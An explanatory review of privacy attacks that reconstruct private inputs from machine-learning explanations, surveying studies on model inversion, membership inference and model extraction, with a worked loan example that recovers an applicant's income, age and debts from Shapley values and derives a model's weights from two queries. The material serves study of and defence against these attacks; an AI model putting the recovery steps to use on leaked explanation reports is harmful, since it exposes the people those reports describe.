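# Reconstructing private inputs from the explanations of machine-learning models

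## Inputs, predictions, explanations and what an attacker wants

Explanation-based reconstruction is a privacy attack on machine-learning services. Many services return an explanation with each prediction, such as a score for how much each piece of submitted information counted. Because the service computes the explanation from the submitted information, an attacker who obtains the explanation can sometimes work backwards to that information, or to one sensitive part of it. The research literature is still small. *SoK*, a systematic survey (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), found 25 studies up to August 2026 in which an attacker exploits explanations. The attacker recovers private records or attributes in only four of them, and in the other 21 tries to copy a model or find out whose data was used to train it.

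A loan applicant enters private figures on a lender's website, including income, existing debts, missed payments and age. A model scores the application and the lender refuses it. When the applicant asks why, they receive an explanation listing how much each entry counted for or against approval. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) use this case to motivate their work in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, and they read European data-protection law as giving the applicant a right to such an explanation. They also point out that these explanations differ in what they contain. Some print the applicant's entries next to the scores, so no attack is needed to read them. The privacy question concerns explanations that show only the scores, which a lender or an applicant might think harmless to pass on.

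Some notation helps. The target model $f$ is the deployed model whose outputs the attacker exploits. The query record $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is what the applicant submits, with one number for each of $n$ features. The prediction $f(x)$ may be a bare label, such as "refused", or a confidence score. Oksuz and colleagues write the explanation as

$$e(x) = \phi(f, x; R)$$

where $\phi$ is the explanation method and $R$ stands for anything else the method needs, such as a comparison record or the model's gradients. An explanation report is a copy of $e(x)$ for one query record, as someone stores it, sends it or shows it. The attacker wants $x$, or some part of $x$.

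### The main kinds of explanation

In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 57 studies, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) sort explanation methods by how they work. Feature-based methods give each input feature a number for its influence on the prediction, and the set of these numbers is called a feature attribution. Example-based methods return a data record instead.

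The gradient is the simplest feature attribution. It measures how fast the model's output changes as one feature changes while the others stay fixed. If an extra 1,000 of annual income would raise the applicant's approval score by 0.02, the gradient for income is 0.02 per thousand. Gradients exist only for models whose output changes smoothly, such as neural networks, and raw gradients are noisy. Two refinements are common. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a record of zeros, to the actual input. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input.

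LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients. It makes many variants of the applicant's record with slightly different incomes and debts, runs each one through the target model, and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. The formula approximates the model fairly well only near this applicant. Its coefficients, perhaps +0.3 for income and −0.5 for missed payments, are the explanation.

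For images, a feature attribution is a saliency map, with one value per pixel or region. If a hospital's model flags a chest X-ray as a likely cancer, the map might be bright over one small patch of lung and dark elsewhere. Gradients can produce such a map, and so can Grad-CAM, which combines the internal feature maps of an image-recognition network into a coarser picture of the regions that mattered.

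A counterfactual explanation is a similar input that would have received a different decision. The lender might show the refused applicant a copy of their record with debts of 9,000 instead of 14,000, and say that it would have approved that version. People find this kind of explanation easy to act on. It is also a full record in the same format as $x$, and close to $x$ by design.

### Shapley values

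The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. In machine learning the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add features to a reference sample, a fixed record that serves as the point of comparison. Luo and colleagues give the formula for feature $i$ as

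$$s_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{f(x_{[S \cup \{i\}]}) - f(x_{[S]})}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

- $N$ is the set of all feature numbers, from 1 to $n$.
- $S$ is any set of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty set, and $|S|$ is its size.
- $x^0$ is the reference sample, for instance a typical applicant. It does its work inside the next symbol.
- $x_{[S]}$ is a hybrid record. It has the applicant's values for the features in $S$ and the reference sample's values for all the others.
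- The difference on top is the marginal contribution of feature $i$: how far the output moves when that feature switches from its reference value to the applicant's value, with the features in $S$ already switched.
- The binomial coefficient counts the sets of the same size as $S$. Dividing by it, and by $n$, gives equal weight to every position at which feature $i$ could join.

Luo and colleagues illustrate one term of the sum with a four-feature example. The reference sample is (3, 9, 2, 8) and the record is (6, 0, 3, 4). The marginal contribution of feature 1 to the set {2, 3} is $f(6, 0, 3, 8) - f(3, 0, 3, 8)$. Feature 4 keeps its reference value of 8 in both inputs because it is not in the set. Three sets of size two leave out feature 1, so this difference has weight $\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{12}$ in the sum. The Shapley value of feature 1 is the weighted sum of this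 difference and seven others, one for each remaining set that leaves out feature 1.

The formula implies that a record's Shapley values add up to $f(x) - f(x^0)$, the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. It also implies that a feature gets a value of exactly zero if the applicant matches the reference sample on it, since switching it changes nothing. A different choice of $x^0$ can change all the values while the applicant's record stays the same, so they mean little to someone who does not know the reference sample.

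Computing the values exactly takes a lot of computation, because the number of hybrid records doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20 features. Commercial services therefore average over a sample of the orders. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, Google's service allowed at most 50 orders. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a widely used set of methods, also approximates the values. The values in a real explanation report usually contain some random error as a result, and anyone trying to recover the inputs from them has to allow for it.

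### What different attacks recover

Model inversion means using a model's outputs to recover all or part of a private record. A successful attacker on the loan service recovers the applicant's income, debts and age, exactly or within some margin. Attribute inference recovers one hidden attribute, such as the applicant's sex or race. Oksuz and colleagues class it as partial model inversion because it recovers part of a record, but they insist on a separate measure of success for it. Someone who always guesses the most common answer will often be right about a yes-or-no attribute but almost never about a whole record.

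Membership inference yields a single bit, namely whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) set out the basic version by training a model to distinguish a target model's predictions on its training data from its predictions on unfamiliar examples. For a lender's model, a positive answer could reveal that a particular person once borrowed from that lender.

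In model extraction, the attacker copies the model itself. For example, a rival lender sends many applications, collects the answers, and trains a surrogate model that gives nearly the same decisions. This mainly harms the company that owns the original. Oksuz and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, it breaches the owner's confidentiality and not anyone's privacy. They include it in their survey partly because an attacker can use the surrogate model for inversion or membership inference.

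### Origins: warfarin doses and faces

Model inversion began in medicine and did not at first use explanations. Warfarin is a blood thinner whose proper dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. A research consortium had published a linear formula that predicts a patient's dose from genetic markers, age, height, weight, race and other medicines. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether someone could run such a formula in reverse to infer a patient's genetic markers from the dose.

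Their attacker holds the model, a patient's actual dose $y$, some or all of the patient's other attributes, and figures for how common each attribute value is. When the genetic marker $x_1$ is the only unknown, the attacker fills in each possible value $v$ in turn, runs the model on the completed record, and computes

$$r_v = \mathrm{err}\big(y, f(v, x_2, \dots, x_t)\big) \cdot \prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

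The term $\mathrm{err}$ is large when the predicted dose is close to the actual one, and $p_i(x_i)$ is the frequency of the value filled in for feature $i$. The known features contribute the same factor to every candidate, so the ranking depends on how well $v$ fits the dose and how common $v$ is. The attacker guesses the value with the highest score.

VKORC1 has three possible genotypes, and always guessing the most common one is right for 36% of patients. The attack was right for up to 58%, about five percentage points less than a model that Fredrikson and colleagues trained directly to predict the genotype. For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common genotype, which is right for 75% of patients. Their directly trained model did no better, so the attack was probably limited by how little a linear model can extract about that gene.

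Trying every candidate is infeasible for a photograph with some 10,000 pixels. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, instead used the confidence scores that face-recognition services return next to a name. They trained three recognisers on photographs of 40 people and gave the attacker only a name. The attacker starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the confidence for that name, until the score stops improving. On the simplest recogniser this took 1.4 seconds on average. Paid online workers then saw the resulting face next to five photographs. When the right person was among the five, they picked that person up to 87% of the time. The other two recognisers, both larger networks, produced fainter and blurrier faces.

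The fast version of this attack requires access to the model's internals. An attacker with black-box access, who can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's parameters, has to estimate each nudge from thousands of queries. This took about a minute for the simplest recogniser but would have taken 50 to 80 days for either of the others. Rounding the confidence scores to the nearest 0.05 was enough to spoil the reconstructed face.

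This procedure searches for an image that the model strongly associates with a name, without using any particular photograph as input, so the result is probably closer to a composite of the person's training pictures than to a copy of one. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) also aimed to recover training data, and extended inversion to deep neural networks, on which earlier attempts had given unconvincing results.

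### Training records and query records

The 2014 and 2015 attacks threaten people whose data was used to train a model. The loan applicant is in a different position, because the lender finished training the model before the application arrived and may never add it to a training set.

For an attacker to recover a training record from a model, the parameters must contain some trace of that record, whether a near-copy or a faint statistical imprint. A query record doesn't need to have left any trace in the model, because the service calculates the explanation from the applicant's figures at the moment of the query, and the result carries information about $x$. Suppose a bank employee had written the scoring rule by hand, with no training data. If the rule took income into account, its Shapley values would still depend on the applicant's income, and an attacker could still try to work back from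 them. Oksuz and colleagues likewise say that the risk exists even if the model never memorised the record.

The design of Luo and colleagues' experiments rules out memorisation. They trained the target model on 60% of each dataset. They used another 20% both for testing and as the attacker's auxiliary data, which are records the attacker already holds that resemble the victims'. They attacked only the remaining 20%, which they had not used to train the target model.

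The older studies give mixed results on how much an attack's accuracy depends on whether a person was in the training data. In the warfarin work, the attack on VKORC1 was just three percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients, so most of its advantage came from the general link between gene and dose. Membership mattered more for the decision tree that Fredrikson and colleagues attacked in their 2015 paper. They used a published tree, trained on a survey about steak preferences and risky behaviour, to infer which respondents had admitted to cheating on a partner. Given the tree's full description, the attack found only 21% of them, but with no false positives. Its precision was much worse on people outside the training data.

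A lender could therefore protect its training data perfectly and still expose a current applicant's data. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (July 2025) point out that attribute inference puts a system's active users at risk, whereas membership inference concerns only the limited group in the training set. They accordingly define model inversion as the use of model outputs to reconstruct or infer "missing information in query datapoints".

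A value is "missing" here if the attacker does not know it. The applicant's record itself has no blanks, since the applicant stated an income and the model used it. In statistics, by contrast, a missing value is a blank cell in a dataset, which an analyst fills with an estimate. How much is missing depends on the attacker. A stranger who finds an explanation report lacks the whole record, while a colleague of the applicant may know everything except the debts.

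In the experiments of Allana and colleagues, the attacker sees explanations without predictions and tries to infer one yes-or-no attribute at a time, such as sex or race in census records. They trained the target models on 67% of each dataset and drew the attacked records from the rest, so those records can accurately be called queries. The term "private input" fits less well in a variant they describe from earlier work, in which the developer removes the sensitive attribute from the training data and the attacker infers it anyway. If the model does not take the attribute as an input, the applicant never submitted it, and the attacker can only deduce it from other features that correlate with it. A separate test is needed to show whether such a deduction is more than informed guessing.

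## Why an explanation can reveal more than a prediction

A prediction is usually one number, such as a lender's approval score, or a few numbers. A model that sorts inputs into $c$ classes returns $c$ confidence values. These add up to one, so only $c-1$ are free. A feature attribution has one number per feature. The six real datasets that Luo and colleagues attacked have between 14 and 170 features, but only two or three classes. For the dataset with the most features, which concerns truck faults, the prediction has one free number and the attribution has 170.

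An attribution can also contain the prediction. Shapley values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference sample's. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, calls this property local accuracy. Anyone who knows the reference sample's score can therefore add the Shapley values in a report to it and get the applicant's score. But nobody can work out the Shapley values from the score alone, because a score of 0.45 doesn't determine how much of it came from income and how much from debts. Integrated gradients has the same additive property, with its baseline record in place of the reference sample, but LIME doesn't guarantee it.

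The extra numbers in an explanation can provably make a model easier to copy. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied neural networks with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $h$ units, which have $dh + h$ parameters. An ordinary query returns one number, so copying such a network takes on the order of $dh$ queries. A query that also returns the gradient yields about $d$ numbers, and they prove that on the order of $h \log h$ such queries are enough, provided that no hidden unit's weights are a combination of the others'. For a network with 1,000 inputs, this reduces the number of queries roughly a thousandfold.

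The count of numbers in an attribution is only a rough guide to what an attacker can recover, because some of the numbers may repeat information in the others. Take the model $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ with the reference sample (0, 0). Changing only one feature from its reference value leaves the product at zero, so the two features split the output equally and each has the Shapley value $x_1 x_2 / 2$. The records (2, 6) and (3, 4) both produce the attribution (6, 6), so an attacker who sees it learns only that the product is 12, which the prediction already reveals. A single number can also reveal more than the count suggests. If every entry on a loan application is a whole number and the lender reports the score to ten decimal places, perhaps only one plausible application fits.

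### Exact recovery from a linear model

The clearest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = b + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

Write $r$ for the reference sample. When feature $i$ switches from its reference value to the applicant's value, the output changes by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. The other features make no difference, since their terms are the same before and after the switch and cancel out. Toma and Kikuchi, in *Mitigation and Evaluation the Risk of Feature Inference Attack*, prove this as a lemma. Every marginal contribution of feature $i$ is therefore the same number, and so is their average, the Shapley value:

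$$s_i = w_i (x_i - r_i) \quad\text{and hence}\quad x_i = r_i + \frac{s_i}{w_i}$$

Lundberg and Lee give the same formula for SHAP values, assuming the features are independent and replacing $r_i$ with the average of feature $i$ over a dataset. Integrated gradients also reduces to this formula, because a linear model has the same gradient at every point on the line from the baseline to the input.

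Suppose the lender's model uses income in thousands, age and number of debts, and an attacker knows its weights and the reference sample. The attacker then obtains an applicant's explanation report, which shows only the three Shapley values.

| | Income | Age | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $w_i$ | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Reference value $r_i$ | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Shapley value $s_i$ in the report | 0.30 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
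| $s_i / w_i$ | 15 | −15 | 4 |
| Recovered value $x_i$ | 55 | 30 | 9 |

The applicant earns 55,000, is 30 years old and has nine debts. The recovery is exact.

Now give the same attacker the score instead of the report. With $b = -0.5$, the reference sample scores 0.50 and the applicant 0.45, and the difference of −0.05 is the sum of the three Shapley values. The attacker knows every parameter of the model and can write down one equation:

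$$0.02\,x_1 + 0.01\,x_2 - 0.05\,x_3 = 0.95$$

The equation has three unknowns, which are age, income and number of debts. A 45-year-old with an income of 40,000 and six debts satisfies it, and so does a 30-year-old with an income of 45,000 and five debts. The attacker can rule out most records and guess which of the rest is most typical of loan applicants, but studying the model further will not show which one is correct.

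The attacker doesn't need inside knowledge of $w$ and $r$, because two applications of their own reveal both. If they submit (50, 40, 6), the service returns the Shapley values (0.20, −0.05, −0.05). If they submit (30, 60, 2), it returns (−0.20, 0.15, 0.15). For each feature, the weight is the difference between the two Shapley values divided by the difference between the two inputs:

$$w_1 = \frac{0.20 - (-0.20)}{50 - 30} = 0.02, \quad w_2 = \frac{-0.05 - 0.15}{40 - 60} = 0.01, \quad w_3 = \frac{-0.05 - 0.15}{6 - 2} = -0.05$$

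The reference values follow from the first application, as $r_i = x_i - s_i/w_i$:

$$r_1 = 50 - 10 = 40, \quad r_2 = 40 + 5 = 45, \quad r_3 = 6 - 1 = 5$$

Two queries are enough for any number of features if the queries differ on every feature and no weight is zero. With scores alone, the attacker would need four queries to learn the three weights and $b$, and would still have only one equation in three unknowns.

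Many practical models are similar to this one. Logistic regression is linear until its last step, which converts a sum into a probability. The formula holds exactly if the service computes Shapley values on the sum, but fails if it computes them on the probability. The reasoning also applies to models that add up a separate curve for each feature. Each feature's Shapley value is then the height of its curve at $x_i$ minus the height at $r_i$, and an attacker who knows the curve can work out $x_i$ if the curve only rises or only falls. When features interact, as in the product $x_1 x_2$, there is no general formula, and attackers have to learn the relationship from examples.

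### Noisy values and unimportant features

Services that average over a sample of the feature orders return Shapley values with some random error $\epsilon$. Sampling causes no error in a linear model, since every order gives the same contribution, but we can add noise to the loan example to show its effect. An error of $\epsilon$ in a feature's Shapley value becomes an error of $\epsilon / w_i$ in the recovered feature. If the typical error is 0.03, the attacker misjudges income by about 1,500 and age by about three years.

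Luo and colleagues analyse the noisy case with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Zero bits means that it reveals nothing, and each further bit roughly halves the range in which the unknown value probably lies. They write the reported value as $s_i = h(x_i) + \epsilon$, where $h$ stands for the whole calculation with the other features and the reference sample filled in. They then assume that both $s_i$ and $\epsilon$ follow Gaussian distributions, or bell curves, with variances $\sigma_{s_i}^2$ and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. This gives

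$$I(x_i; s_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s_i \mid x_i)}{P(s_i)}\right] = \frac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{\sigma_{s_i}^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}$$

The numerator inside the brackets is a bell curve as wide as the noise, because only the noise in $s_i$ is uncertain once $x_i$ is known. The denominator is a bell curve as wide as the full spread of $s_i$ across applicants. Taking the logarithm gives the log of the ratio of the two widths plus two squared terms, which cancel on average because they have the same average size and opposite signs.

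Suppose applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of 15,000. With a weight of 0.02, variation in income contributes a standard deviation of 0.30 to the Shapley values, ten times the noise of 0.03. The ratio of variances is 101 rather than 100 because $\sigma_{s_i}^2$ includes the noise. The report therefore carries about 3.3 bits about income, which narrows the uncertainty tenfold, from 15,000 to 1,500.

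The information falls to zero only if noise accounts for all the variation in $s_i$, which would make the value useless as an explanation. Luo and colleagues conclude that an attacker can always learn something from meaningful Shapley values.

Unimportant features stay hidden for the same reason. In the linear case the formula becomes

$$I(x_i; s_i) = \frac{1}{2} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{w_i^2 \sigma_{x_i}^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}\right)$$

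and it approaches zero as $w_i$ does. If the weight for age were 0.0002 instead of 0.01, a standard deviation of 15 years would spread the Shapley values by only 0.003, a tenth of the noise. The report would carry less than a hundredth of a bit about age, and dividing by the weight would produce a typical error of 150 years. At a weight of exactly zero, every applicant's true value is zero and there is nothing to divide. When Luo and colleagues attacked a synthetic dataset in which three of twelve features mattered, the average error was 0.04 to 0.06 for those three and about 0.12 to 0.13 for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. An unimportant feature is not always safe, though, since an attacker may be able to guess it from important features that correlate with it.

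The formula depends on assumptions that often fail. One is that the Shapley values follow a Gaussian distribution. Luo and colleagues found no significant departure from this in two datasets, but that doesn't show that the assumption holds. It can't hold for a yes-or-no feature in a linear model with little noise, because the Shapley values then cluster around two points. Such a feature contains at most one bit, but the formula's result keeps growing as the noise shrinks. The error may not be Gaussian either. The version of SHAP used by Microsoft and IBM estimates the values by regression, and Luo and colleagues note that it comes with no theoretical bound on its error.

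More seriously, $h$ also depends on the other features. Their variation across applicants adds to $\sigma_{s_i}^2$, and the formula counts it as information about $x_i$. In the model $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ with no noise, the formula gives infinite information about $x_1$, although the attacker learns only the product. When features interact strongly, the result is therefore better read as a measure of what $s_i$ reveals about the whole record.

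Even a correct figure would not provide a way to extract the information. Luo and colleagues motivated their attack with a theorem in an earlier version of their paper, but have since withdrawn it because of an error in the proof. They now rely on the observation that no two records in their experiments had the same set of Shapley values, though they say most types of model don't guarantee this.

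### Added leakage

An attacker who recovers an applicant's income with the help of an explanation might have recovered much of it without one, from the score and from general knowledge of who applies for loans. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define what the explanation contributes as a difference between two versions of the same attack:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

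$M$ is a measure of success, $A$ the attack, $o$ the prediction output, $e$ the explanation, $K$ the attacker's auxiliary knowledge and $Q$ the number of queries allowed. The difference is the added leakage, with the sign reversed if $M$ measures error. For example, suppose an attacker can estimate income to within 5,000 for 30% of applicants from scores and typical figures, and for 90% once they also have the explanation reports. The added leakage is 60 percentage points. The lender would expose 30% of applicants even if it gave no explanations.

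The definition requires everything except $e$ to stay the same, but many studies change several things at once. *Please Tell Me More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a membership-inference attack on image models. The attacker uses an explanation to rank the regions of an image by importance, gradually alters the most or least important ones, and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack scored 0.915 to 0.931, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a variant that divided up the image without using any explanation also did much better than older attacks. Some of the improvement therefore came from sending many altered copies of each image, which an attacker can do whether or not the service provides explanations.

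Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, conclude that explanations expose sensitive attributes more than predictions do. They compare the results of their attack on explanations with those of an attack on predictions from a separate paper by Aalmoes and others. The two papers used the same experimental setup but different attacks, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in method. Duddu and Boutet also compare explanations alone with predictions alone, while the formula compares both together with predictions alone. Oksuz and colleagues prefer designs like that of a 2022 model-extraction study by Yan and others, which trained copies of image classifiers with and without explanations in one framework. Explanations raised the copies' accuracy by 1.25 points on handwritten digits and by 9.25 points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

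An explanation can leak a lot of information without adding to what an attacker can learn from other sources. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested whether gradients reveal if an example was in the training data. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training examples, so small changes to those examples barely affect the output and their gradients are small. An attack based on this pattern worked on shopping records and hospital stays. The researchers then trained attacks on combinations of the explanation, the prediction and the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the true label. These attacks did no better than one using the strongest single source, and the explanation leaked almost nothing more to an attacker who already had the loss. In the loan example, by contrast, algebra guarantees that the Shapley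 values determine what the score alone does not.

The failure of one attack is also weak evidence that an explanation is safe. On census records, an attack that Luo and colleagues designed for Shapley values had an average error of 0.077 with Shapley values and 0.188 with LIME explanations, compared with 0.193 for random guessing. They attribute the poor result on LIME to a mismatch between the attack and the explanation, and say that LIME would need its own attack. These figures don't measure how much an explanation leaks beyond the prediction, because the baseline is random guessing rather than an attacker who has only the prediction.

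### Does more detail always mean more leakage?

Oksuz and colleagues reject the general rule that an explanation leaks more the richer it is or the more faithfully it reflects the model, and the linear model shows why. Several results fit the rule, however. Milli and colleagues copied a digit classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. Oksuz and colleagues also cite studies in which a more varied set of counterfactuals made a model easier to copy, and in which several saliency maps of one image made the image easier to reconstruct.

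The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, whatever the input, so one gradient query reveals all the weights, as Milli and colleagues point out. For the loan model, the gradient is (0.02, 0.01, −0.05) for every applicant. This explanation is perfectly faithful and has as many numbers as the Shapley values, but it contains no information about the applicant. In the networks that Milli and colleagues studied, the hidden units divide the possible inputs into regions, and all inputs in a region share one gradient, so the gradient reveals at most which region a record is in.

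The gradients alone don't reveal the applicant's record, but some services multiply each gradient by the feature's value. For the applicant, this gives (1.10, 0.30, −0.45), and dividing these numbers by the weights recovers the record. Shokri and colleagues treat the two formats as equivalent, which is correct for membership inference because that attacker already has the record. The formats are not equivalent for an attacker trying to reconstruct the record, who can do so only from the multiplied gradients.

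Processing a gradient can also make it less useful to an attacker. Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021), in *MEGEX*, copied image classifiers without any images of their own. Their attack trains a generator network to produce inputs on which the copy and the target model disagree, which requires knowing how the target's output changes with each pixel. Earlier attacks estimated this from extra queries, but a plain gradient explanation gives it exactly. With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, the copy reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for the earlier method. Oksuz and colleagues report that in a later version of the study, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped the attack on two easier image sets but were less effective on CIFAR-10. Both methods require more computation from the service than a plain gradient, but they average over many points, and the attack needs the gradient at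 one exact point.

The evidence on membership inference is harder to interpret. Shokri and colleagues found that attacks on SmoothGrad and LIME did no better than guessing. However, LIME is slow to compute, so they tested it only on models trained on 1,000 records, and at that size the attack on plain gradients also failed on the shopping data. LIME therefore leaked less than gradients only on the hospital-stay data. The researchers suspect that SmoothGrad and LIME leak little because both rely on altered inputs unlike anything in the training data, on which the model behaves more or less arbitrarily. They consider this a flaw, because an explanation of a model that has memorised its training data should reflect the memorisation. If they are right, the result counts against the idea that richer explanations leak more, but supports a link between faithfulness and leakage.

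For images as well, the number of values is a poor guide to how much an explanation reveals. Oksuz and colleagues developed an earlier extraction attack, AUTOLYCUS, that uses LIME and SHAP to choose its queries. It worked well on several tabular datasets, but explanations with a value for every pixel did not help it copy an image model. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) looked for better predictors of membership leakage across 15 explanation methods, and traced the leakage to how sparse an attribution is, whether it contains extreme gradients, and how sensitive it is to small changes in the input. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that more detail raises the risk when it preserves the particular quantity that an attack uses.

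That quantity may be spread over several reports. Suppose an attacker cannot query the lender but obtains both the applicant's gradient report and Shapley report. The gradient report, (0.02, 0.01, −0.05), contains nothing about the applicant. The Shapley report, (0.30, −0.15, −0.20), is hard to interpret without the weights. Dividing each Shapley value by the corresponding gradient gives (15, −15, 4), so the applicant earns 15,000 more than the reference sample, is 15 years younger and has four more debts.

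## How an attacker gets hold of an explanation

The loan examples so far have assumed that the attacker already has the applicant's report. In practice the attacker has to get it, and how they do so determines whose data is at risk. Oksuz and colleagues sort the published attacks into five groups by how the attacker gets the explanation.

### The five routes

The simplest way for an attacker to get an explanation is to query the service like any other customer and read the explanation it returns. In a 2020 study by Aïvodji and others, the attacker sent 1,000 queries about census records to a service that answered with counterfactual explanations, and used the replies to train a copy of the model. The copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time, although the attacker knew only how common each value of each feature was in the data.

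An attacker can also produce an explanation that the service never offered. LIME needs only a model's answers, so anyone who has a record and can query the model can run LIME on that record, even if the service has switched off its own explanations. Ma and others (2024) carried out membership inference in this way against image models that return only a label. Their attacker already has the image, estimates which of its features matter, and uses the estimate to choose which altered copies to send, up to a limit of 500 queries. Producing an explanation is harder in model inversion, because the attacker doesn't have the record. They can still train a model to guess the explanation from the prediction, but the guess contains no more information about the record than the prediction does.

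The third route uses an explanation that the service produced for someone else. In the attack Luo and colleagues describe, the attacker sends invented applications to the service, collects the explanations, and learns from these pairs how inputs relate to Shapley values. The attacker then obtains a real customer's explanation and reconstructs the customer's data from it. Customers might post their explanations on social media. A lender might send them to an outside firm to check the model for bias, or to find out whether its applicants have started to differ from the people in the training data. Luo and colleagues worry that customers and lenders will send explanations unencrypted because they underestimate how sensitive the Shapley values are. Zhao and others (2021), who reconstruct images, also consider explanations that an attacker intercepts or takes from breached storage.

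The fourth route is privileged access. Developers and auditors can compute quantities that a public service would never return. One is self-influence, which measures how much a training record affects the model's error on that record. Cohen and Giryes (2024) use it to tell whether a record was in the training data. The calculation requires access to the model and to information about its training. Many insiders with that access could probably open the training data directly, so the attack matters most when a company lets someone inspect the model but not the data.

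Finally, a company may release a general description of its model, such as a small decision tree that imitates a complicated neural network. People can study the tree without querying the service, and the company can't take it back. Naretto and others (2022) found that such a description can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original model does. It could also help someone interpret an applicant's report, even if it was published before the applicant applied and so contains nothing about the application. For example, a published linear approximation would give rough values for the weights needed to turn Shapley values back into inputs.

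### Why other people's reports matter most

An attacker who sends a complete record to a service already knows its contents, so the explanation that comes back can teach them about the model but not about the record. General descriptions don't concern any particular query, and self-influence concerns training data. For query records, the main danger is therefore that an attacker obtains an explanation of somebody else's record. Three of the four inversion studies in the review by Oksuz and colleagues include this route.

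To avoid confusion, Oksuz and colleagues recommend that every study name three parties: the caller who sends the record to the service, the person the record describes, and the attacker. An applicant who fills in a lender's online form is both the caller and the person described. If a broker fills it in for them, the broker is the caller. In Luo and colleagues' attack, the attacker starts out as the caller, sending records that describe no real person. By the last step, the attacker is working on a report that the service correctly issued to a customer, and is neither the caller nor the person described. Even if the service checked that customer's identity, it may have no control over where the report went next.

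The remaining inversion study is Duddu and Boutet's work on sensitive attributes, which Oksuz and colleagues assign to the first route. That makes sense when the model doesn't take the sensitive attribute as an input. For example, an attacker could submit what they know about a colleague and try to infer the colleague's race from the explanation. It makes less sense when race is one of the inputs, because whoever submits the query must supply it. An attacker who doesn't know the colleague's race would then need an explanation from somebody else's query.

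A stored report also remains a risk after the lender has made its decision. Luo and colleagues argue that regulators should consider a right to have explanations forgotten alongside the right to receive them.

### What "black-box" leaves out

Security researchers usually contrast black-box attacks with white-box ones, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters. "Black-box" is too vague once a service returns explanations. For example, three lenders might all keep their parameters secret, but the first returns only "refused", the second adds a counterfactual explanation and the third adds the gradient. Attacks on all three would count as black-box, but if the third lender's model is linear, a single reply reveals every weight, so keeping the parameters secret gives no protection.

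Oksuz and colleagues therefore describe an attack by six items:

$$\mathcal{T} = \langle G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q \rangle$$

The attack of Luo and colleagues would look like this:

- $G$ is the goal, here to recover a customer's private features.
- $K_M$ is what the attacker knows about the model. They don't know its parameters.
- $O$ is the prediction output, here a confidence score for each class.
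- $A_E$ is how the attacker gets explanations. The service returns some for the attacker's own queries, and the last one comes from a customer's report.
- $K_D$ is the auxiliary data. Luo and colleagues study one attacker who has records resembling the customers' and another who has none.
- $Q$ is the number of queries, and whether the attacker can adapt later queries to earlier answers. Luo and colleagues report results with only 100 queries.

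The two attackers differ only in $K_D$, and the word "black-box" covers both.

Even the number of queries is hard to compare between studies, because a query to one service can reveal much more than a query to another. One request for a LIME explanation may make the service run its model hundreds of times, and one gradient for a photograph contains a number for every pixel.

The most important omission is how the attacker obtains the victim's explanation. In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey of security problems with explanations, Pachl, Langer and colleagues write that inversion attacks typically assume "a black-box scenario with query-access only". Taken literally, this would mean that the attacker obtains the explanation by submitting the victim's record, and so already has the record the attack is meant to reconstruct. Besides query access, attacks on query records need a way to obtain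 an explanation that the service gave to someone else.

### How much evidence there is

Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 attack studies. Thirteen concern model extraction, nine membership inference, and four inversion or attribute inference, with one study counted under both extraction and membership inference. The last four appeared between 2021 and 2024. Two of them, by Luo and colleagues and by Toma and Kikuchi, recover table records from Shapley values. Duddu and Boutet infer single attributes, and only the study by Zhao and others reconstructs images.

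Oksuz and colleagues started with papers they already had, followed up references in earlier surveys, and made targeted searches for newer work until 2 August 2026. The review was not designed to find every relevant paper. They included a study only if it tested an attack that uses an explanation and described the attacker clearly enough to identify how they get the explanation. They left out attacks on the gradients that computers exchange while training a model together, since these are not explanations. They discuss using counterfactual explanations to re-identify people, but don't count it as inversion.

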